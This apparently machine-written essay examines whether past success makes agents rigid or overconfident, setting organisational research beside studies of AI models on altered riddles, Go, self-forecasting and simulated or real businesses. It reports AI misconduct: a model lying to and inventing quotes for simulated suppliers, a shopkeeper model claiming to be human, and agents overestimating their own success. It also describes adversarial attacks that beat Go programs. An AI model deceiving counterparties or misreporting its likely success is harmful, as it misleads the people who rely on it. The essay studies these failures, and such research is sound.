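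An agent may have to notice for itself that a method has stopped working. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three interchangeable groups of tools for scheduling tasks. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without warning during a 90-turn session. After a switch to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its turns, compared with 98% when nothing changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 94% to 66%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 80% to 39%.

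GPT-5.5 coped best because it often called several groups in the same turn, which wasted calls but usually meant that one of them worked. A short instruction to reuse whatever had worked last, and to switch groups after a failure, raised its score for choosing only the working group from 0.14 to 0.86. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.38 to 0.74, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and a fourth model, MiMo V2.5, improved only slightly.

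Ye's agents persisted with tools that no longer worked, but the experiment can't show whether their earlier success was the cause. Any agent that had already tried the new group had seen it fail, so it might have avoided that group because of the hot stove effect. The experiment had no comparison agent that started its session with the new group working.

### Altered riddles and mathematics problems

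Training can create similar habits, and starting a new conversation doesn't remove them. For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered all 60 questions, original and altered, ten times each, and 100 adults answered six questions each.

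| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick. That could just be a reaction to strange questions, so the researchers also measured how well each model had memorized each riddle by giving it the first 40% of the words and asking for the rest. Each standard deviation increase in recall was associated with 43% higher odds of solving the original riddle and 24% lower odds of solving the altered one.

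This is good evidence of a trap, because familiarity with the old problem was correlated with worse results on the new one. But the correlation doesn't establish that familiarity caused the worse results. A proper test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the riddles in its training data and one without.

Memorizing an answer doesn't have to cause the mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the same number of riddles almost word for word (43%), but Gemini solved more than twice as many of the altered ones. Like the Grandmasters, it could find a better answer even when it had memorized the familiar one.

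None of the nine models used extended reasoning, which means working through a problem at length before answering. They were prompted to give one answer and a one-sentence explanation. More reasoning might help a model notice that the trick is gone, but it also gives the model more opportunity to reason its way back to the familiar problem.

The second effect was more common in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered 84 competition-style mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles that resemble famous ones but have simple answers. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never grows. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the Fibonacci sequence, which is the answer to the famous version. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, which a model interpreted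 as a typing error.

The table compares accuracy with extended reasoning switched off and on. The mathematics problems are altered versions of questions from the AIME contest.

| Model | Mathematics, off | Mathematics, on | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7% | 20.8% | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4% | 29.6% | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7% | 46.7% | 73.3% | 52.8% |
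| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% | 46.1% | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered its accuracy on the originals from 73% to 29%. Hints that the question contained no errors and that the model should follow it as written helped less on the altered problems, raising accuracy to 36–43%.

These models could solve many of the altered problems, since they did better with extended reasoning switched off, so a simple lack of skill doesn't explain the drop. But switching it off doesn't remove the effects of a model's past success, and Jang and colleagues didn't identify which part of training made the models so rigid. To demonstrate a trap, they would have to show that practice on the standard problems caused the errors. Some of the errors may even have been sensible guesses, because a person who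 sends a famous problem with one odd word may well have made a mistake.

The models in that study are also old. Extended reasoning can reduce fixation. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), models had to discover a hidden rule by testing examples, and thinking mode usually raised their success rate. Models did better when they ran more tests that could disprove their current guess. A prompt to think in opposites improved the results in all eleven combinations of model and mode. This task is easier than an altered riddle in one way, because it has no famous answer to mislead the models.

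### The hole in superhuman Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In 2022 researchers trained a program, the attacker, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after using less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training.

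The attacker loses to amateur Go players. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, which KataGo fails to defend. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move, it lost 72% of its games against the attacker.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the program's training games from positions with rings. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But a new attacker that built bigger rings won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when that version examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker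 exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move, but was less effective against deeper search.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against nine attackers in turn, each adapted to the latest version. The final version beat all nine in most games but lost 42% of its games to the next attacker, again at 65,536 positions per move. For the third defence, they trained a program with a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was at fault. An attacker beat that program in 78% of games.

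The original weakness could come from unfamiliar input. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and if neither side attacks a ring, it gets no practice in defending one. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may also discourage exploration, because the program only meets an opponent with the same strength and approach. It could then settle on a way of judging whether groups are safe that wins nearly every game but fails on rings, which would be a competency trap. However, they reached their suggestion by ruling out the type of network as the cause, and they didn't test whether more success in self-play makes the weakness worse.

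Unfamiliarity is a weaker explanation for the retrained programs' failures, because these programs had seen many rings and still failed on variations that people handle easily. They may have needed more examples, or their early training may have left them with a way of judging groups that later examples didn't replace, which would resemble the primacy bias found in other networks. A researcher could test for this effect of early training by training one program on ring positions from the start and another on the same positions only after it had become superhuman. If the second program stayed more vulnerable, its earlier competence would be part of the cause.

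The attackers also had a large advantage, because they could play as many practice games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that wasn't learning from its losses. A rival firm might search for the trading system's weaknesses in this way, but a factory wouldn't.

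## Does success in one field mislead an agent about another?

An agent with wider goals than a Go program has to decide whether to enter new fields. It can overreach if it judges its chances in a new field by its record in the old one, even if it is ready to drop its old methods. A Go program never has to decide whether to play a different game.

### A record with few failures

Levinthal and March explain how simply becoming good at its work can mislead a learner about other fields. As it practises and specializes, it builds up a record of mostly successes. That record is a fair guide to how it will do at more of the same work, but if the learner uses it to predict results elsewhere, it will greatly overestimate its chances.

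Suppose one superb trading system in ten has broad abilities and a 90% chance of running a factory well, while the other nine have a 20% chance. A system that doesn't know which kind it is should put its chance at 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%. If both kinds trade equally well, another million profitable trades should leave this estimate where it is. The mistake is to carry over the success rate from trading. (In practice, skill at trading may be some evidence of broader ability. Success then justifies a little more confidence about the factory, but only as much as the real chance has risen.)

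Some human habits make the error worse. According to Levinthal and March, people tend to credit their successes to ability and blame their failures on luck, so those who succeed often come to underestimate risks. Confident people also interpret results in their own favour, which hides some of their failures.

Rare events are especially hard to learn about from experience. If a nuclear plant has a one in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year, an engineer who works there for 30 years has a 97% chance of never seeing one. The engineer's record would probably look just as clean if the plant were a hundred times safer. For this reason, Levinthal and March expect nuclear safety engineers to be overconfident and scientists who hope for a major discovery to be underconfident.

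### When to attempt a costly task

How much harm a wrong estimate does depends on the stakes. Suppose an attempt gains *G* if it succeeds and loses *L* if it fails, while declining it gains and loses nothing. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected result of trying is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is positive when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

With *G* = 1 and *L* = 3, the agent should go ahead only if its chance of success is above 75%. An agent that believes its chance is 77% expects to gain 0.77 − 0.23 × 3 = 0.08, so it tries. If its true chance is 22%, it loses 0.78 × 3 − 0.22 = 2.12 on average. The agent applied the rule correctly but loses because it overestimated its chance.

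The same error would be harmless with different stakes. If success gained 9 and failure lost 1, trying would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 10%, so the agent should try whether its chance is 77% or 22%. Overconfidence changes the decision only when the estimated chance is above the threshold and the true chance is below it.

Success in one field can also lead an agent to skip precautions. Suppose the agent in the first example can run a trial that reveals whether the full attempt would succeed, but doing so reduces its payoff by 0.2. The trial is worth running if the agent puts its chance of success between 20% and about 93%. If the true chance is 22%, an agent that believes it is 77% would run the trial and gain 0.02 on average, while an agent that believes it is 95% would skip the trial and lose 2.12 on average. The trading system that builds a factory without a pilot line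 makes the same mistake as the second agent.

An agent that is too pessimistic also loses out, because it passes up attempts that would have been worthwhile. As with the hot stove effect, it may never discover its mistake, because it avoids the attempts that would reveal it.

### Firms that buy other firms

Acquisitions are a useful test because a firm can do the same kind of deal many times with very different targets. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Learning by Doing in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2022) suggests that experience helps a buyer bargain, and that knowing the industry helps it judge what a target is worth. Experience could also cause negative transfer, in which lessons from one task make an agent worse at another.

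Early studies found that acquisition experience helped, but *The impact of organisational and managerial acquisition experience on MA performance* (2014) notes that their samples were narrow. One covered only 42 buyers in manufacturing between 1975 and 1979. *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance* (Haleblian and Finkelstein, 1999) examined 449 acquisitions and found a U-shaped pattern, in which firms did best with either no experience or a great deal of it. Deals also went better when the target resembled the firm's earlier targets.

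One study of corporate acquisitions concludes that a firm with a little experience applies its lessons to deals where they don't fit, while a firm with a lot of experience has learned to tell which deals are different. Its example is the tobacco company Philip Morris, which bought the Miller brewery in 1969 and made it a success. Philip Morris then bought the soft drink maker 7-Up, which it thought was reasonably similar, and used the same strategy. The business lost $25 million and Philip Morris sold it. *Understanding Acquisition Performance* (Finkelstein and Haleblian, 2002) studied 96 organizations and again found that similar acquisitions did better.

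The wider evidence is less dramatic. In *Does Experience Improve Acquisition Performance?*, Langosch and Tumlinson combined 89 studies covering 83,132 deals. They measured the link between experience and results with a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and adjusts for the other factors each study measured.

| Studies included | Number of studies | Average partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
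| All | 89 | 0.03 |
| Deals within one industry | 23 | 0.00 |
| Deals in two related industries | 7 | −0.02 |
| Deals in many industries | 59 | 0.04 |
| Cross-border deals in many industries, judged by accounting results or similar measures | 15 | 0.14 |

On average, experience helps slightly. At a correlation of 0.03, it accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in results, and at 0.14, about 2%. In the table, experience tends to help more where deals differ more, which is the opposite of what negative transfer would predict. Langosch and Tumlinson suggest that complicated deals leave a beginner more to learn. None of their groups of studies showed a reliably negative effect.

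This doesn't rule out the U-shape, because a correlation measures a straight-line trend. If results first fall and then rise with experience, the fall and the rise can cancel out. The table also compares whole studies, and a study that covers many industries may include many firms that each buy in only one. Negative transfer probably happens in some deals, but it doesn't seem to be the usual effect of experience.

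The acquisition results also don't show whether companies failed because of overreach or attachment to old methods. Philip Morris may have overestimated its chances with 7-Up, or estimated them reasonably and then run the business badly by treating it like a brewery. A researcher would need the company's forecast from before the deal to tell which.

### Diversification and confident executives

Firms that expand into new industries seem to lose value. In *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value*, Philip Berger and Eli Ofek (1995) compared diversified US firms with what their businesses would have been worth separately. Between 1986 and 1991, the firms were worth 13% to 15% less on average. The loss was smaller when their businesses were in related industries.

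But firms that diversify may have already differed from other firms before they did so. In *Explaining the Diversification Discount* (2002), José Manuel Campa and Simi Kedia controlled for the characteristics that lead firms to diversify, and the loss in value shrank or even became a gain. If firms diversify because their original business is running out of opportunities, their low value is poor evidence that success led them to overreach.

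Research on chief executives comes closer to measuring confidence. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate counted executives as overconfident if they kept options on their own company's shares long after it would have been prudent to cash them in. Their odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher than those of other executives, and the difference was largest for deals that took the firm into a new line of business. Their companies' share prices fell by about 0.9% around the announcement of an acquisition, compared with 0.12% for other executives' companies.

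This is fairly good evidence that confidence leads to expansion, but it doesn't show where the confidence came from. Some executives may have been just as confident before they had achieved anything, in which case success didn't trap them.

In *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?* (2008), Matthew Billett and Yiming Qian followed individual buyers from deal to deal. Buyers were more likely to make another acquisition if their earlier ones had done well, but investors reacted worse to the later deals than to the first ones. Managers also bought more of their own company's shares before later deals, which suggests they had become more optimistic. Billett and Qian attribute this to managers taking too much credit for their early successes.

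### How much of the decline is luck?

Later deals could succeed less often than first deals even if nobody became overconfident. Suppose 1,000 firms each make one acquisition, and every deal has a 50% chance of success regardless of who makes it. The 500 firms that succeed buy again, and the others stop. Among the firms with two deals, the success rate drops from 100% on the first to 50% on the second, although experience has done no harm. The drop disappears if the comparison includes the first deals of all 1,000 firms.

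This is regression to the mean, and it could also produce part of the U-shape in acquisitions. If firms differ in skill as well as luck, the ones still buying after ten deals will tend to be the better ones. In a sample of repeat buyers, results could therefore fall after a lucky start and rise again later without any firm learning anything. Luck is a weaker explanation for why deals with familiar targets go better, since its effect should fade equally for all targets. But familiar targets may be easier to manage if they are also close to the buyer's own business.

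Regression to the mean can also cause overconfidence. Levinthal and March point out that the people an organization promotes have, on average, had better luck than they should expect in future. If results depend equally on skill and luck, a manager whose record is two standard deviations above average should expect to be only one above it next time. A manager who expects to match that record is overconfident, and would have been less so with a record closer to average.

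Developers can make the same mistake when they choose between AI systems. Suppose they run 20 trading systems, each with a 50% chance of beating the market in any year. There is a 47% chance that at least one of them beats it five years in a row. If the developers then put that system in charge of a factory, its perfect record is no evidence of skill even at trading. But they can check this more easily than a company can, by running the system on new data before they give it the new job.

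Falling results therefore can't establish overreach. The clearest evidence comes from comparing what the agent forecast beforehand with what happened. Such forecasts are hard to get from executives but easy to get from AI models.

### Can AI models predict their own success?

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. In the first, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately attempted them. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

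Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. The researchers measured this by the probability that a task the model solved had received a higher estimate than one it failed, where 50% is no better than guessing. Estimating the overall success rate and ranking tasks are separate skills, since a model that adds 30 percentage points to every estimate is overconfident but can still rank tasks perfectly.

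More capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at ranking tasks, though most Claude models still ranked them worse than several Llama and GPT models did. More capable Llama and GPT models were not clearly better in either respect.

In the second experiment, a model received nine contract offers, one at a time, each for one programming task. It could decline a contract, or accept it and either earn $1 for a correct program or lose $1 for an incorrect one. Because the possible gain and loss are equal, the model should accept any contract on which its chance of success is above 50%. Its earlier decisions, programs and results stayed in the conversation. The instructions also included a warning that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

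The researchers took the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that they had all failed. They adjusted the tasks slightly for two models released later. They used all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so half of all contracts were solvable. A model that accepted every contract would break even, as would one that declined half at random. A model that accepted half and succeeded at 70% of those would earn an average of 20 cents per contract offered, and one that judged every contract correctly would earn 50 cents.

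All the models remained overconfident to the end, predicting success more than half the time even after failing about half the contracts they could see. Their behaviour varied more:

- GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero.
- Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profit rose.
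- The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

The successful models improved mainly by declining more contracts. Their ability to tell good contracts from bad ones improved only slightly, but they already had some, and being more cautious let them use it.

Barkan and colleagues then found that the decisions made sense given each model's own estimates. In nearly every case, the model accepted when its estimate was above a certain threshold and declined when it was below. The models were also risk-averse, accepting only at better than even odds. This explains why a small fall in confidence could lead to many more refusals. Like the agent in the worked example, the models lost money because they applied a sensible rule to an inflated estimate.

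In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 longer programming tasks, with up to 70 tool calls for each task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Most models' estimates did not improve as the models learned more about the task, though the researchers had expected them to. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others.

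The Sonnet models grew confident faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail. Their ranking of tasks therefore improved at first, then got worse as their confidence in the failing attempts caught up. Most of the OpenAI models got better at ranking tasks as they went along.

The contract experiment also fits poorly with Levinthal and March's explanation. They describe a learner that sees too few failures, but these models could see recent failures and stayed overconfident. Their estimates were inflated by something already present when the session began, which could have been a long record of success in training or just the confident tone of the text they learned from.

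### Confidence before and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder programming tasks. One copy of a model did the work, and a second copy estimated the first's chance of success. The second copy could read the existing code but couldn't run it. The table gives its average estimates before the work began, after the work was finished, and after the work was finished when the researchers asked it to look for bugs before estimating.

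| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The worked example uses Gemini's estimate of its success rate after finishing, 77%, and its actual success rate, 22%. At that point, the decision is whether to use the result. If a good program gains 1 and a faulty one loses 3, using all of Gemini's programs would lose an average of 2.12 per task. Before starting, Gemini expected to succeed almost every time, so it would have accepted nearly any stakes.

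Seeing the finished program didn't help the models tell success from failure. In all three cases, the estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible program reassures the reviewer. One model gave a task a 45% chance of success because it might not be able to find the name of a particular browser setting. It raised this to 82% after seeing a tidy solution, but the solution failed.

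Looking for bugs lowered all three models' estimates, but that doesn't always mean they judged the programs better. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good programs as for bad ones, so subtracting 12 points from each estimate would have worked as well. The other two models lowered theirs more for bad programs, which suggests they found some real faults, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

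The models weren't always overconfident. When another copy of Claude Opus 4.5 judged the model's work partway through, its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way in to 17% at three quarters, below the true rate of 27%. But the estimate fell by similar amounts whether the attempt succeeded or failed, so an agent that gave up whenever its confidence dropped would have abandoned both kinds of attempt.

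All these models now have much stronger successors. A better model solves more tasks, which brings its success rate on a fixed test closer to its predictions even if its self-knowledge doesn't improve. An agent that always predicts 77% is right on average once it succeeds 77% of the time. But an agent with growing ambitions will move on to harder work, where the same prediction will again be too high. Greater ability improved the estimates in only one of the three model families that Barkan and colleagues tested, so the newest models' greater ability doesn't show that they estimate their chances well.

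### Training agents to expect failure

Developers can reward an agent for accurate forecasts as well as for success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent state its confidence at every step of a task and scored each statement by

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *c* is the stated chance of success, and *Y* is 1 if the whole attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent gets the highest average score by stating its true chance. If that chance is 22%, saying 22% scores 0.83 on average and saying 77% scores 0.53.

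The main test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The gap between its stated confidence and its success rate, averaged over different levels of confidence, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the exact reward. Training improved its forecasts without reducing its success rate, which stayed at about 20%.

Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts go on for longer. An agent could close most of the gap between its confidence and its success rate by reporting the same low confidence every time. This agent also learned something about individual tasks. Among the early steps where it was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between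 56% and 66%.

The agent mainly got better at recognizing which tasks it would fail. It didn't clearly improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although a version trained on text adventure games did so in its first few steps. An agent needs only the first skill to decide whether to take on a task, but it needs the second to know when to stop and start again.

Hathidara trained the agent separately for each environment, so the results don't show whether honest forecasting carries over to a new one. It may not, because this agent learned low confidence in an environment where it usually failed. An agent trained the same way on trades, 95% of them profitable, would be rewarded for reporting 95% confidence. If it learned only that number, it would be perfectly calibrated at trading but badly overconfident in a factory. Training on many kinds of task, including some beyond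 the agent's abilities, should make this less likely.

### Does AI confidence spill over?

None of these three AI studies tests whether success in one field makes a model more confident in another. They show overconfidence within a field, mostly programming. A model could be equally overconfident about everything without success having caused it, which would still lead to bad decisions but wouldn't be a competence trap.

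Researchers could easily extend the nine-contract experiment by giving some copies of a model nine programming tasks it can solve and other copies nine it can't. They would then ask every copy to estimate its chances at something unrelated, such as negotiating a lease, and measure how well it negotiates, in case the earlier tasks affect that too. If both groups negotiate equally well but the copies that solved their programming tasks give higher estimates, confidence has carried over from programming to negotiating.

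Spillover from training would be harder to escape than spillover within a conversation, and detecting it requires a different test. Suppose a model estimates its chance of negotiating a good lease at 50% but succeeds 20% of the time. After long, well-rewarded training in trading, its estimate is 70% and its success rate is 25%. Its confidence has risen by 20 points and its success rate by 5, so better performance doesn't account for 15 points of the rise in confidence.

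The researchers would then need a comparison copy that trains for just as long on trading problems it mostly fails. If its confidence about leases rises as much as the successful copy's, the increase came from the training itself rather than from success. If only the successful copy becomes overconfident, the researchers will have found in an AI model the overconfidence that follows success, which Levinthal and March described in firms.

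## How do AI agents fare with broad, long-running goals?

Running a business is a reasonable test for an agent whose goals go beyond the work it has practised, because it takes many skills and the results of a decision may not appear for weeks. Several groups have let AI models run simulated or real businesses, and others have given them open research problems. Most of the models did badly, but a beginner would too, so poor results alone don't show that earlier success hindered them.

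### A simulated software company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) put 16 AI models in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. Each agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has left after 500 simulated days. If the balance falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends. The agent manages the company by writing Python programs. It has a database of sales, complaints and other records, and 34 tools for jobs such as setting prices, buying advertisements and negotiating with large customers.

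The simulator contains 26 groups of customers. Each customer has a hidden budget and a hidden standard for how good the product must be at a given price. Customers subscribe if the product meets that standard and cancel when it no longer does. The agent has to infer what they want from cancellations, support requests and posts on a simulated social network. It can't sell to some groups until it has paid for the market research that reveals them.

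The market also keeps changing. Customers' preferences drift, the economy goes through booms and slumps, and competitors raise the quality that customers expect. Competitors match general product improvements faster than improvements aimed at one group of customers. Most costs are due immediately, while subscribers pay monthly and a research project can take weeks.

Each model ran the company three times, with the same random seed for the market each time. The table shows some of the results.

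| Agent | Cash after its best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 |

Of the other ten models, six finished their best runs with less than $80,000 and four went bankrupt in every run. Only three of the 16 models made a profit over the full 500 days in any run. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through a run, but its best run ended with $33,000.

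Ranking models by their best run favours erratic ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run placed it second among the models, but its companies in the other two runs went bankrupt at around day 190. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but it didn't make money in any run.

The rule-based program doesn't use a language model. It sets its prices once, sells to a single group of customers, and spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for them. From day 20, it also spends $750 a day on advertising. After that it adjusts little except its support spending and computing capacity.

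The program had two advantages over the models. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the same simulated market and reported the best. They also let it look up which advertising channel worked best for its customers, which the models had to work out from sales data. Its score therefore doesn't prove that any simple rule would beat a capable model, but it shows that an agent could keep one strategy for 500 days in this changing market and still finish ahead of every model. Rigidity therefore can't have been the main reason the models fell short.

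Lack of skill explains much of the gap between the models. Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which went bankrupt in every run, put a smaller share of their advertising money into the best channel than they would have by choosing at random. They also made much larger errors than Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in forecasting their own cash four weeks ahead. Those forecasts came from the first four weeks of the simulation, when the companies had had little time to succeed.

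The better models also made more use of the advantage of serving specific groups of customers. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for such groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20.

The software around a model also affects its performance. Fable 5 did worse when it worked through Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse through Codex. Both are tools for programmers, and the models took fewer actions per simulated day with them. Chen and colleagues suspect that the tools' built-in instructions on software engineering were the cause. If so, an approach that suits programming made the models worse at business, but that approach came from the instructions, and a user could remove the harm by changing them.

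### Why did Claude Opus 4.8 stop investing?

Claude Opus 4.8 comes closest to a competence trap. In its best run, it tried many strategies early on and attracted more customers than Fable 5. Once it had built up cash reserves, it became more passive, collecting money from existing customers while spending little to keep them. By the middle of the simulation it had no customers left. Fable 5 kept revising its plans, held on to a smaller group of customers until the final week, and ended with about five times as much money.

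Harvesting a business, by no longer spending to keep its customers, makes sense near the end. Suppose a company takes in $100,000 a month and has to spend $60,000 of that to keep its customers. If it stops spending, its income halves every month. With two months left, stopping at once nets $150,000, while spending for one more month and then stopping nets $140,000. With eight months left, stopping at once nets about $199,000, while spending for six more months and then stopping nets $390,000. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran down its customers, but it had none left by about day 420 and finished with $11.31 million.

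A comfortable reserve could have caused the mistake by removing the pressure to look for new customers, as Levinthal and March describe in firms. But some models are passive without having succeeded at anything. Claude Opus 4.7 began cutting its spending and protecting its cash much earlier in the same simulation. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything, and almost all chose to sleep for most of the time. One model, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

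Competitors in the simulation get stronger over time, so Opus 4.8 may also have let its customers go because it judged, rightly or wrongly, that they were no longer worth keeping, rather than out of complacency.

The scores also changed a lot between versions of the paper. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports earlier scores of $47.15 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5, all better than the rule-based program's. The program's score has stayed the same, and the revised paper doesn't explain why the models' scores fell. In the earlier account, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that kept trying new strategies as conditions changed, although it lost all its customers midway in that version too. Because the description of Opus 4.8 reversed between versions, it is weak evidence about what success does to the model.

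### Vending machines and real shops

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, is a simpler business simulation. An agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and has a year to make as much money as possible. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, and has to cope with late deliveries, demands for refunds and suppliers who try to cheat it.

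Some models do well at one simulation and badly at the other:

| Model | CEO-Bench, best run | Vending-Bench 2, average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | about $5,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07 million | $10,937 |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.05 million | $8,314 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | $7,524 |

Claude Opus 4.7 lost 93% of its money in the software company but made almost twice as much as Fable 5 from the vending machine. Chen and colleagues point out that a vending business can grow steadily once the agent has found good products and suppliers. Their software company has to lose money before its investments pay off. In Fable 5's best run, the balance first fell to about $626,000 by day 30. An agent that protects its cash will therefore tend to do better with the vending machine.

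Opus 4.7's caution could be a competence trap if the model learned to be careful with money in one kind of business and then carried the habit into another, but nobody has shown that this happened.

Newer models have raised the top score. GPT-6 Astra averages $15,515, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 at about an eighth of Astra's running cost. But newer models don't always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5's $11,182, and Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422.

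Some of the profit comes from lying. In one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had for months charged prices about a fifth lower than the real ones. In another, a supplier matched a quote that Opus 5.5 had made up. Chen and colleagues criticize the Vending-Bench tests because a language model plays the supplier and may reward promises that a real supplier would not believe. Training a model to score well on such a test could teach it to treat suppliers in a way that works for a simulated year but ruins a real business, and the model would then have been better off succeeding less in the simulation.

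Real shops have been harder for AI agents to run. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money, at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic upgraded the model for a second phase. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal later persuaded an AI shopkeeper in their newsroom to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes another AI-run shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

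An AI shopkeeper that gives away its stock could be following a habit that has worked elsewhere. Developers train chatbots to please the person they are talking to, and a shopkeeper who does that will hand out discounts. Researchers could test this by comparing versions of a model with more and less of this training, as long as both could handle the basic tasks of running a shop.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models had to invent real businesses as well as run them. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), three models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The models had bank accounts, web hosting and email, but they couldn't send sales messages to strangers and had to deliver every order within 24 hours. The businesses sold things like funeral programmes and overnight translations, and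 all 15 lost money.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

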